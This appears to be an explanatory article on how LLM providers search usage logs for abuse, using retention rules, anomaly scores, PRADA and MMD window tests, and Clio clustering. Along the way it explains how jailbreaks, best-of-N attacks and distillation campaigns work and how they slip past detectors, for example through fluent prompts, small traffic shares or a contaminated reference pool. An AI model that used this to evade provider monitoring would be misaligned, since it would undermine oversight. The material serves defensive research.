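# Detecting Abuse in the Usage Logs of Large Language Models

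## What usage logs record and how abuse shows up in them

Log-based abuse detection means searching a language model provider's usage records for people who break its rules. A large language model is a program that answers written requests. Most people reach one through a company that runs it, either a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud host such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, which offers developers' models to its own customers. Some customers type into a website or an app. Others, mostly businesses, connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests and collect replies. Either way, the company can keep a usage log that records each request, when it arrived, and which account sent it.

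Providers already filter many messages as they arrive, but logs help them find abuse made up of messages that are harmless individually and look suspicious only when read together. How much a detector can find depends on what the log records, and logs for some business customers record very little.

### The fields of a log line

The most complete entries in a usage log hold the prompt, the reply, the time, the account, its payment details and the network (IP) address. Many entries also include scores from content classifiers, which are smaller models that rate a message for categories such as violence or hate. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs for its API, for example, may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

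Microsoft gives a more detailed list to customers who keep their own logs. It advises them to record a request ID and a session ID, the end user's ID and IP address, the name of the application, the length of the reply, the content filter's verdict, the first 80 characters of the prompt, and a hash of the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical prompts always have the same hash, so a customer can spot repeats without storing the full text. But changing even one character produces a completely different hash, so this method can't detect lightly edited copies of a jailbreak.

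According to Khilar (2026) in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, providers first try to link accounts through network, payment and device details. A determined attacker can remove those signals, leaving only the text.

### Who sent the request

An API account often belongs to a company with thousands of users of its own, and the provider sees them all as one customer. Several providers therefore let the company attach a user identifier to each request.

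OpenAI's version is a field named safety_identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends filling it with a hash of the username or email address, but does not require it. The identifier does not carry over between APIs or sessions unless the customer sends the same value again. It lets OpenAI block one end user when it might otherwise have to cut off the whole organization. OpenAI cannot currently undo such a block, even if it was a mistake.

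Anthropic has a similar field for an opaque user ID, which it may use to help detect abuse. A bug report on a developer forum, *AI Gateway*, shows that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fills this field with separate IDs for the device, the account and the session. A newer scheme, still in beta, gives each end customer a profile. The fields in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* include country, account status, sign-up date and hashes of the name and email address. A separate profile type marks companies to which a platform resells access. The platform supplies all of this information, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify it.

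Azure customers can send Microsoft an end-user ID, a source IP address and an application name with each request. All three are optional, and a request with a misspelled field name still succeeds, so a customer can wrongly believe it is sending them. Microsoft uses a separate user field to give each end user an abuse score between 0 and 1, which it shows on a dashboard.

These schemes work well when the customer is an honest company with a few bad users, but much less well when the customer is the abuser, since the customer decides what goes in the field.

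### How long the text survives

The usual limit on keeping API logs is 30 days. OpenAI keeps its API abuse logs for up to 30 days unless the law or the protection of its services requires longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for API text, but if a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a different default, under which the company retains no conversation text except for certain models, so 30 days is best read as a maximum.

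Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention on every platform for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5 and its successors. The requirement applies even to most customers whose contracts otherwise rule out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that become visible only across many requests.

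How much traffic Amazon Bedrock keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it stores nothing for some other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. AWS does not pass the retained text to the model's developer, so someone who uses the same model through Bedrock and through Anthropic directly leaves text in two logs, and neither company has both.

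On Azure, Microsoft may sample a customer's prompts and replies for review once its systems detect signs of abuse. It also stores text for human reviewers, but its current description gives no retention period. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's help forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the description no longer included an earlier 30-day figure. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, replied that the service still kept text for up to 30 days.

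Under zero-data-retention contracts, the provider discards prompts and replies once it has answered, but some data usually remains. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI still holds images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. A detector can use retained classifier results to count how often an account triggers a classifier, but it cannot compare the wording of discarded prompts.

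Both developers are now trying to get around this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which the text is stored where the customer controls it, or encrypted with the customer's keys, while automated checks look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, in which automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic and send alerts straight to the customer. Alerting the customer suits cases of stolen credentials, where the customer is the victim, but it assumes that the customer is not the one misusing the model.

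Even the usual 30-day retention period can be too short. Khilar's detector, which looks for groups of accounts making related requests, compares each week with the four weeks before it, which just fits within that period. But one of its methods for setting alarm thresholds uses eight past weeks, so a provider that deletes text after a month would have to compute each week's scores before the text is deleted and save them.

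### Abuse that single messages do not reveal

Four kinds of abuse recur in work on usage logs:

- Reused jailbreaks. A jailbreak template is a reusable text meant to make a model answer requests it would refuse, with a slot for the request itself (the payload). People copy templates from one another and swap the payload.
- Scraping and distillation. Scraping is the bulk collection of a model's replies. In a distillation campaign, someone uses those replies, without permission, to train another model; Anthropic has reported one that ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
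- Resale of access. A customer buys access and sells it on, so that one account carries the requests of many strangers.
- Automated content production. Scripts turn out spam or filler articles in quantity. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, a description of Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, report a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam aimed at search engines. Anthropic banned it.

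A classifier that reads one message at a time has little evidence of abuse in these cases. A math problem sent to build a training set looks like any other math problem. An article written to clutter search results may read much like one written for a shop's website, and a resold request is a genuine request from a real person.

Jailbreaks are a partial exception, because the wording of a template can look suspicious. But in best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works. A classifier that scores each variation separately could misjudge any one of them, while anyone who reads them in sequence can easily see the attack.

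The simplest remedy is to add up the scores of individual messages. On Azure, Microsoft classifies each message for harmful content, then scores the customer's pattern of use by how often such content appears and how severe it is. Signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, raise the score. An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged text, and a person reviews it if the model's confidence is too low. This method catches customers whose messages are repeatedly flagged, but it misses a distillation campaign in which every message scores zero. To detect such a campaign, a detector has to examine messages together instead of scoring each one separately.

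### Five units a detector can judge

| Unit | What it contains | What can show up there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One request, sometimes with its reply | The wording of a known jailbreak, or text unlike ordinary traffic |
| Session | A run of requests from one account, bounded by a conversation or a gap in time | One instruction repeated with small changes |
| Account | Everything an account sends over days or weeks | Unusual volume, or repeated violations |
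| Cluster | Prompts or conversations with similar content, from any number of accounts | One template or task arriving from many places |
| Whole traffic | All requests in a period, taken together | A sudden shift in the mix of topics |

Whether a campaign is detected can depend on whether a test examines single accounts, groups of accounts, or all traffic. Khilar simulated a distillation campaign by planting 50 accounts in real chat traffic. The accounts sent math problems from a public training set, and none sent more than a typical user. Tests of individual accounts detected the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. A test of the whole week's traffic detected it in 71%, and a test that searched for a group of accounts whose queries were unusual when taken together detected it in 93%.

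Larger units have drawbacks. A provider can act on a single prompt before the model replies, whereas a cluster may take days to form, by which time the scraper has the data. Larger units also require stored text, so the retention limits apply to them. They also pick up benign coordination, in which legitimate users send similar requests at the same time, such as a class with one homework deadline or a company running the same script from several accounts.

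### Measuring similarity of meaning

To find prompts that say the same thing in different words, detectors turn each text into an embedding: a list of numbers, produced by a neural network trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

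The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose "How do I restart my router?" becomes (3, 4, 0), "My wifi box needs a reboot, what do I press?" becomes (4, 3, 0), and "Write a sonnet about autumn" becomes (4, −3, 12). The first two vectors each have length 5, and their dot product is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, although the two messages share hardly any words. The first and third have a dot product of 12 − 12 + 0 = 0, so their similarity is 0.

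A cluster is a group of prompts or conversations whose embeddings lie close together. Embeddings are close when the texts are about similar things, even if the writers' intents differ. If a security trainer and a fraudster both ask for a sample phishing email, their prompts will have nearly the same embedding.

### Three error rates

The detection rate is the share of abusive items that a detector flags; many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive.

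Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are abusive, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 legitimate accounts. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, but its precision is only about 48% (90 of 189 flagged accounts) because legitimate accounts far outnumber abusive ones.

"Item" can mean any of the five units, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it counts. Khilar's 93% is the share of weeks in which the alarm went off. When it did, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the planted campaigns, which is excellent precision. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the planted accounts, so a provider that banned every flagged account would have left most of the planted accounts active.

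### WildChat, the public stand-in

Providers rarely let outsiders study their logs, so much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. Khilar's English subset of the one-million-conversation release contains about a million user messages from 98,331 hashed IP addresses over 56 weeks, from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar took another 17 weeks, up to September 2024, from a later and larger release. When Anthropic let outside researchers run analyses of Claude conversations, the researchers tried their setups on WildChat first.

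It differs from a provider's own log in ways that matter for abuse detection. Researchers have to treat each hashed IP address as an account, which merges everyone behind a shared office or university connection. There are no payment details to link accounts with. The traffic is consumer chat, whereas a distiller or reseller may well prefer an API. The topics are different as well: Tamkin and colleagues found that coding was common in both WildChat and Claude's consumer traffic, but WildChat also held a large number of requests to write prompts for image generators. (Their own figures leave out business and API customers, so even this comparison covers only part of what a provider sees.)

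Scale is the hardest difference to correct for. Khilar counted only addresses with at least ten messages in a week, which left 64 to 364 "accounts" to monitor at a time. The 50 planted accounts thus made up 14% to 50% of the population, whereas they would make up 0.05% of 100,000 accounts at a real provider.

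## Flagging prompts and traffic unlike the normal

A provider can search for new attacks without examples of them by learning what ordinary traffic looks like and flagging whatever is very different from it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It is appealing because attackers invent new methods faster than defenders can collect examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that safety systems should rely entirely on a good description of acceptable use, with no list of threats.

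An anomaly detector can score one prompt at a time or compare a whole batch of traffic with earlier traffic. Scoring single prompts works poorly on most jailbreaks. Comparing batches has worked much better for spotting distillation campaigns, though mostly on test data cleaner than a real usage log.

### Distance from the average prompt

The simplest score is the distance between a prompt's embedding and the average embedding of normal traffic. Ordinary straight-line distance works poorly here, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by comparing each deviation with the usual spread in that direction:

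D(**x**) = √[ (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**) ]

Here **x** is the prompt's embedding and **μ** is the mean of the reference embeddings. **Σ** is their covariance matrix, a table showing how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 and 4²/1 = 16. The second point is much more unusual because normal prompts vary less along the second coordinate.

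The correction can matter a lot. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, straight-line distance gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate well because an embedding of 1,000 numbers requires about 500,000 separate variances and covariances. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which applies the distance to a model's internal states, uses a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to keep the estimate stable.

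*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures how far a prompt is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data, and flags the prompt if both distances exceed a threshold. A flagged prompt therefore resembles neither group, and may or may not be harmful.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Normal traffic does not form a single cloud. Coding questions occupy one region of the embedding space and recipes another, and the overall mean may fall in an empty gap between them. A strange prompt in that gap would have a small Mahalanobis distance. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the problem by asking how far away the closest normal prompts are:

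d_k(**x**) = |**x** − **r**_k|

where **r**_k is the k-th closest reference embedding to **x**. Choosing k greater than 1 keeps one stray reference prompt from making its whole surroundings look normal.

Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings then equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity, so distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order. The two questions about restarting a router, with a similarity of 0.96, would be about 0.28 apart. The router question and the request for a sonnet, with a similarity of 0, would be about 1.41 apart.

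### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Predictable text scores low and gibberish scores high.

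Perplexity depends much more on spelling and phrasing than on meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with the small model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling it as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Security teams also use perplexity on ordinary computer logs. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) scores each log entry by its perplexity given the entries before it, on the assumption that attacks leave entries with unusual vocabulary, syntax or order. That assumption is more plausible for machine-written logs, which follow fixed formats, than for what people type into a chatbot.

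Perplexity filters for chatbots became popular in 2023, in response to attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. An automated search chooses the suffix to weaken the model's refusal, and the result usually looks like nonsense. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an early study by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of the suffixes from one such method had a perplexity above 1,000.

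A long, fluent request can hide a short burst of nonsense by lowering the average. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks the text in pieces. Both filters caught every optimized prompt in the test, but they also let through every unmodified request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, because those requests are good English.

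### Results on jailbreaks

The plain distance scores failed badly when Ganguly and colleagues applied them to text embeddings. They used collections of safe instructions as reference data and took harmful prompts from six safety benchmarks. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.54, and nearest-neighbour distance between 0.22 and 0.67. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts, both scores also flagged more than 95% of the safe ones.

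An AUROC of 0.22 is worse than guessing and means that most harmful requests looked more normal than most safe ones. This is probably partly because benchmarks such as AdvBench contain short, direct requests in simple English, while the safe instructions cover many topics and formats.

Ganguly and colleagues got better results with a more complex detector, T3. It embeds each prompt with three different models and records four facts about the prompt's neighbourhood in each embedding space, such as whether the prompt falls inside the region that the reference prompts cover. T3 then learns which combinations of these facts are typical of safe prompts. At the 95% detection rate, it falsely flagged 16% of safe prompts on AdvBench, 45% on JailbreakBench and 78% on BeaverTails. Each figure is for whichever of T3's two versions did better on that benchmark.

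T3 also did well on 46 jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as questions from a student, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of about 4%. But all the safe prompts, for both training and testing, came from one dataset, Dolly, so T3 may only have learned to tell Dolly from everything else. A harder test would have included questions from real students.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested windowed perplexity and four detectors that use a model's internal states on twelve families of published jailbreaks, using four open models. They first set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, but the same perplexity thresholds flagged 12% to 17% of prompts from real users.

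With perplexity thresholds reset using real users' prompts, the average detection rate was only 12% to 25%, depending on the model. Most of the detections were of attacks with strange suffixes. Perplexity caught every prompt in one suffix family on three of the four models, but it did much worse on fluent attacks. Two of the twelve attack families append suffixes, so a filter that caught every prompt in those two and nothing else would average 17%.

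The detectors that read internal states had higher average scores but unexpectedly missed some attacks. One of them, MTK, checks whether a prompt's nearest neighbours inside the model are harmless or malicious examples, then flags unusual patterns. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of suffix attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. The prompts in this family share a template and an underlying request, so their scores are close together, and a small change in the threshold can make MTK catch or miss nearly all of them.

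With a stricter false-positive limit of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged a detection rate above 42% on any model. A provider reviewing millions of prompts would probably need an even lower limit.

### Why unusual prompts are often harmless

Many legitimate prompts look strange because people write in rare languages, paste error messages, ask about obscure chemistry and make typing mistakes. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), an early survey of attacks and defences, notes that Alon and Kamfonas found many false positives when they used perplexity alone.

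Jailbreaks are also rare, so precision is very low. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are jailbreaks, and a filter detects 25% of them and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate prompts, which is about the best that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for perplexity. The filter catches 250 jailbreaks and flags 49,950 legitimate prompts, so only 0.5% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks.

Harmful prompts often read like ordinary text. A role-play jailbreak may be a page of competent fiction with one dangerous request in the middle. Its perplexity is low, and its embedding may be close to those of harmless requests for stories. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on 100 fluent, publicly circulating jailbreaks, and it flagged none at any of five thresholds.

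Some detectors don't try to judge whether a prompt is harmful. *Revisiting JBShield* counts both harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones as "legitimate", and uses Mahalanobis distance to find prompts engineered to confuse the model. This is a more realistic task for a novelty score than detecting harm, because the engineering leaves traces in the model's internal states. The model must then rely on its refusal training to reject plainly worded harmful requests.

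When safe and harmful examples overlap almost completely, distance can't separate them. Ganguly and colleagues tried T3 on pairs of chatbot replies that people had labelled as better or worse. The "safe" replies contained plenty of profanity, and the two replies in a pair often differed by only a few words. No method they tried did much better than chance.

A detector can also learn the known sources of prompts and flag prompts that fit none of them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports that a detector of this kind caught new attack methods better the farther they lay from the closest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 across eleven methods. A new jailbreak that resembles a known source is therefore the hardest to recognize as new, which is one reason operators have to keep retraining detectors as jailbreaks change.

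### Testing a stream of queries: PRADA

Distillation queries are even harder to detect individually. Liu, Guo and Dong scored individual queries from several distillation attacks by Mahalanobis distance and got an AUROC of 0.70. But the thousands of queries in a campaign may, as a group, differ from what normal users send.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early detector built on this idea, designed for image classifiers. Attackers at the time often started with a few real images, made many slightly altered copies, and sent the copies to the classifier to learn where its decisions changed. The copies tended to lie at a few fixed distances from earlier images, whereas the distances between normal users' images roughly followed a bell curve.

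For each new image, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image in the same class. It removes outliers and tests whether the remaining distances follow a bell curve, using the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ a_i d_(i))² / Σ (d_i − d̄)²

Here d_(i) are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their average, and a_i are constants that depend on the values expected in a sorted sample from a bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold, the only setting the defender has to choose.

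The original tests caught every attack without a false positive, but that result depended on attackers creating artificial images. In *D-ADD* (2025), simulated attackers used natural photographs from other datasets, and their W scores were only slightly lower than those of normal users. An attacker who wants to copy a language model can also use natural inputs, since real questions are easy to find.

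Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) confirmed the problem for text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. PRADA in its original form flagged 51.6% of normal users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so an alarm was practically no evidence of an attack.

### The MMD window test

Liu and colleagues propose a more direct comparison. Their detector takes a window of recent traffic and tests whether its queries could plausibly have come from the same mix as past legitimate traffic. The statistic is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of the difference between two sets of data. A window may cover one account, a group of accounts or all requests over a short period. The test works as follows:

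1. Convert every query in the window, and in a large pool of past legitimate traffic, into an embedding of length 1.
2. Define a similarity score for pairs of embeddings, k(**x**, **y**) = exp(−|**x** − **y**|² / 2σ²). It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ controls how fast it falls. Liu and colleagues base it on the median distance between legitimate queries, then average the results over four widths, from half to four times that value.
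3. Draw a random reference batch of the same size as the window from the legitimate pool, and compute the MMD between the two.
4. Repeat with 20 different reference batches and average the results. This average is the window's score.
5. To set the threshold, draw 1,000 pairs of batches from the legitimate pool and compute the MMD for each pair. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values, so 5% of comparisons between legitimate batches exceed it.
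6. Flag the window if its score is above the threshold.

For a window X of m queries and a reference batch Y of n queries, the squared MMD is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(**x**_i, **x**_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(**y**_i, **y**_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(**x**_i, **y**_j)

This is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the reference batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose the average similarity within each set is 0.5. If the window contains ordinary traffic, the average similarity between the sets is also about 0.5, and the result is about 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0. If the window contains different material, the average similarity between the sets might fall to 0.4, and the result would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2.

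No step requires an example of an attack. A provider needs only past traffic that it trusts to be legitimate.

### Detection when attackers hide among normal users

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attacker and normal queries. The attacker queries came from four published methods for copying models: one explores medical knowledge, one wraps reading-comprehension questions in a template, and two draw on Wikipedia text. Each window held 1,500 queries. The table gives average results for MMD and for two older methods, which they adapted to use the same embeddings and windows.

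| Method | False positives | Detection at 5% attacker share | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The sharp rise between 5% and 10% occurs because the expected squared MMD is proportional to ρ², where ρ is the attackers' share of the window. At a 5% share, it is 1/400 of its value for a window of pure attack traffic, and at 10% it is 1/100.

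Larger windows help because they reduce the random noise in the score roughly in proportion to their size. If an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the provider therefore needs a window about four times as large. On five of the pairs, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate from 1.2% to 74.4% when the attacker's share was 5%.

At a 5% share, MMD caught 59% of windows on average, but the rate varied enormously. It caught every window containing the templated reading-comprehension prompts and only 4% of windows in two of the pairs where attackers used Wikipedia text. The normal queries in those two pairs came from SQuAD and BoolQ, question sets based on Wikipedia, so the attackers' text blended in.

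The adapted Mahalanobis test averages the distances of all the queries in a window. At a 5% share it caught more attacks than MMD, but it also raised many false alarms, which were clustered. For the medical pair, its false-positive rate averaged 33.3% across three random divisions of the data, and the reported spread is possible only if the test flagged every normal window in one division and none in the other two. A small difference between the reference and held-out queries in that division had apparently shifted all the scores past the threshold.

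MMD's advantage is mainly its consistency, since Mahalanobis was the better choice in other settings. When the normal queries were news articles, Mahalanobis caught 98.7% of windows at a 5% attacker share with 0.7% false positives, while MMD caught 28.0% with no false positives.

The adapted PRADA looks for distances that are either too regular or too irregular, because text attacks can shift them in either direction. The change improved PRADA considerably but led to strange results. In one pair, it caught 69% of windows when attackers sent a quarter of the queries, none when they sent half, and all when they sent every query. Presumably the score started on one side of the normal range and passed through it to the other side as the attackers' share grew.

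Attackers can also choose queries that look more like normal traffic. In the one case Liu and colleagues tested, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to as little as 70% when attack queries made up 5% of a window. When they made up 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. Choosing such queries also cut the stolen model's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

### Why the false-positive rate is so low

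The MMD test's threshold should produce false alarms about 5% of the time, but the measured rate was 0.3%, or about six in 2,100 windows. The rate is lower because the test sets its threshold using 1,000 calibration values that each compare one batch with one other, whereas each window's score is an average over 20 reference batches. Averaging reduces random variation, so a normal window rarely scores as high as the top 5% of single comparisons.

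Liu and colleagues' figures support this explanation. When they compared each window with only one reference batch, the false-positive rate was 5.3%, close to the intended 5%. With five batches, it fell to 0.3%. The lower rate is useful, but a provider can't assume that a nominal 5% threshold will always produce it. Even with one batch, the method had a lower false-positive rate than PRADA (7.3%) or Mahalanobis (14.2%).

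The choice of "normal" traffic is a more serious concern. In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the normal queries came from research datasets such as film reviews, news articles or yes/no questions. Only the medical pair used real chatbot conversations, taking medical questions from WildChat. Several pairs share a dataset, so the experiment has only eight sources of normal text.

Film reviews are far more uniform than the traffic of a general chatbot, so a batch of encyclopedia sentences stands out among them. Treating film reviews as normal traffic could be realistic for a company that sells a film-review classifier, the kind of service many of these attacks were built to copy. It is a poor model of a service where one user wants a recipe and the next wants help with tax law.

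Randomly splitting each dataset also makes the task easier. Liu and colleagues put 80% of the normal queries in the reference pool and tested on the remaining 20%, so the two parts differ only by chance. Real traffic changes from week to week, such as when students return to school or a company releases a popular app. Liu and colleagues warn that this drift can make the reference pool and the threshold outdated. The detector would therefore probably raise more false alarms on live traffic, which they did not test.

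### Keeping the reference traffic clean

The test also depends on past traffic being legitimate, but a slow attacker's queries may already be in it. When Liu and colleagues added attacker queries to the reference pool so that they made up 1% of it, the detection rate at a 5% attacker share fell from 60% to 31%, though the false-positive rate stayed at 1.1%.

When attack queries made up 5% of the reference pool, the test flagged 63% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of the queries. The attack windows looked normal because the pool now contained the same mixture of queries. The test flagged clean windows because MMD gives the same result whichever set comes first, so a clean window was as far from the contaminated pool as a contaminated window had been from the clean one. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with trusted traffic, controlling what enters the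 pool later, and regularly checking the threshold against recent data.

Even with a clean pool, a large provider has to decide which traffic to put in the window. On a service with a million requests an hour, an attacker would have to send 50,000 an hour to make up 5% of the traffic. A smaller campaign might show up only in a narrower window, where the attacker's share is larger.

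## Clustering conversations by meaning, in batches and in real time

Sorting traffic by subject can make a small campaign much easier to see. The same request from fifty accounts may be a negligible share of a day's traffic but make up most of one cluster. Clustering also doesn't require a reference set of normal traffic or examples of attacks. An algorithm groups similar conversations, and a person or a language model then judges whether a group looks like abuse.

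The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations in batches after they end. Anthropic has used it to find and ban real abusers. Newer monitors sort each request as it arrives, so they can refuse it, but the published evidence for them comes from simulations.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", usually starts with a random sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. Tamkin and colleagues describe the remaining steps as they stood in late 2024:

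1. Extract facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. Software counts the number of turns. A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, identifies the language and summarizes the user's overall request in at most two sentences.
2. Convert each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
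4. Have a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name and describe each cluster. The model reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart.
5. Arrange the clusters in a hierarchy. The larger model proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to one, and renames the categories to fit their contents. The process repeats until only a few broad categories remain.

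In mathematical terms, k-means looks for centres that make this sum small:

Σ_i |**e**_i − **c**_a(i)|²

Here **e**_i is the embedding of summary i, and **c**_a(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Every conversation goes into a cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

The number of categories shrinks by the same factor from each level of the hierarchy to the next. With n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top categories at the top and L levels in all, the factor is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). For 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

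Clio embeds a summary of each conversation because two people can ask for the same thing in very different ways. A one-line request and a twenty-turn conversation may have nearly identical summaries. Which conversations count as similar also depends on what the summarizing model is asked. A question about the topic groups all the cooking conversations together, while a question about the user's prompting style could group people who use the same manipulative phrasing, whatever they are asking for.

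A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. About $45 of that paid for the small model to read every conversation, and naming the clusters cost less than $4.

Random sampling limits what Clio can find. Suppose a campaign produces 200 of the 10 million conversations a service handles in a month, and an analyst samples 500,000. On average, the sample will contain 10 conversations from the campaign. If a typical cluster holds about 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate, those 10 will probably go unnoticed in a larger group of harmless ones. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because they could show abusers how much coordinated traffic they can send without forming their own cluster. Clio is also unsuited to finding a single, extremely dangerous conversation.

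### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the other half. Summaries of the flagged conversations were accurate slightly more often (98% against 93%). Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

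Another test ran Clio's whole process on 19,476 invented conversations, spread evenly over 20 topics and 15 languages. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned each to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 invented conversations about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude was evasive both when it wrote the test conversations and when it summarized them. Some of the 18 harmful topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

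These figures show that Clio's clusters describe what people discuss reasonably well. They are much weaker evidence that Clio can catch abuse, because every topic in the tests had around a thousand conversations. A real abuse campaign may be far smaller than the legitimate traffic on the same subject.

### The privacy steps

Clio's ordinary reports are meant to let staff study usage without reading anyone's conversations. Four precautions protect users:

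- The summarizing model must leave out names, contact details and all other proper nouns.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that describes clusters must also leave out private information.
- Another model audits the finished descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

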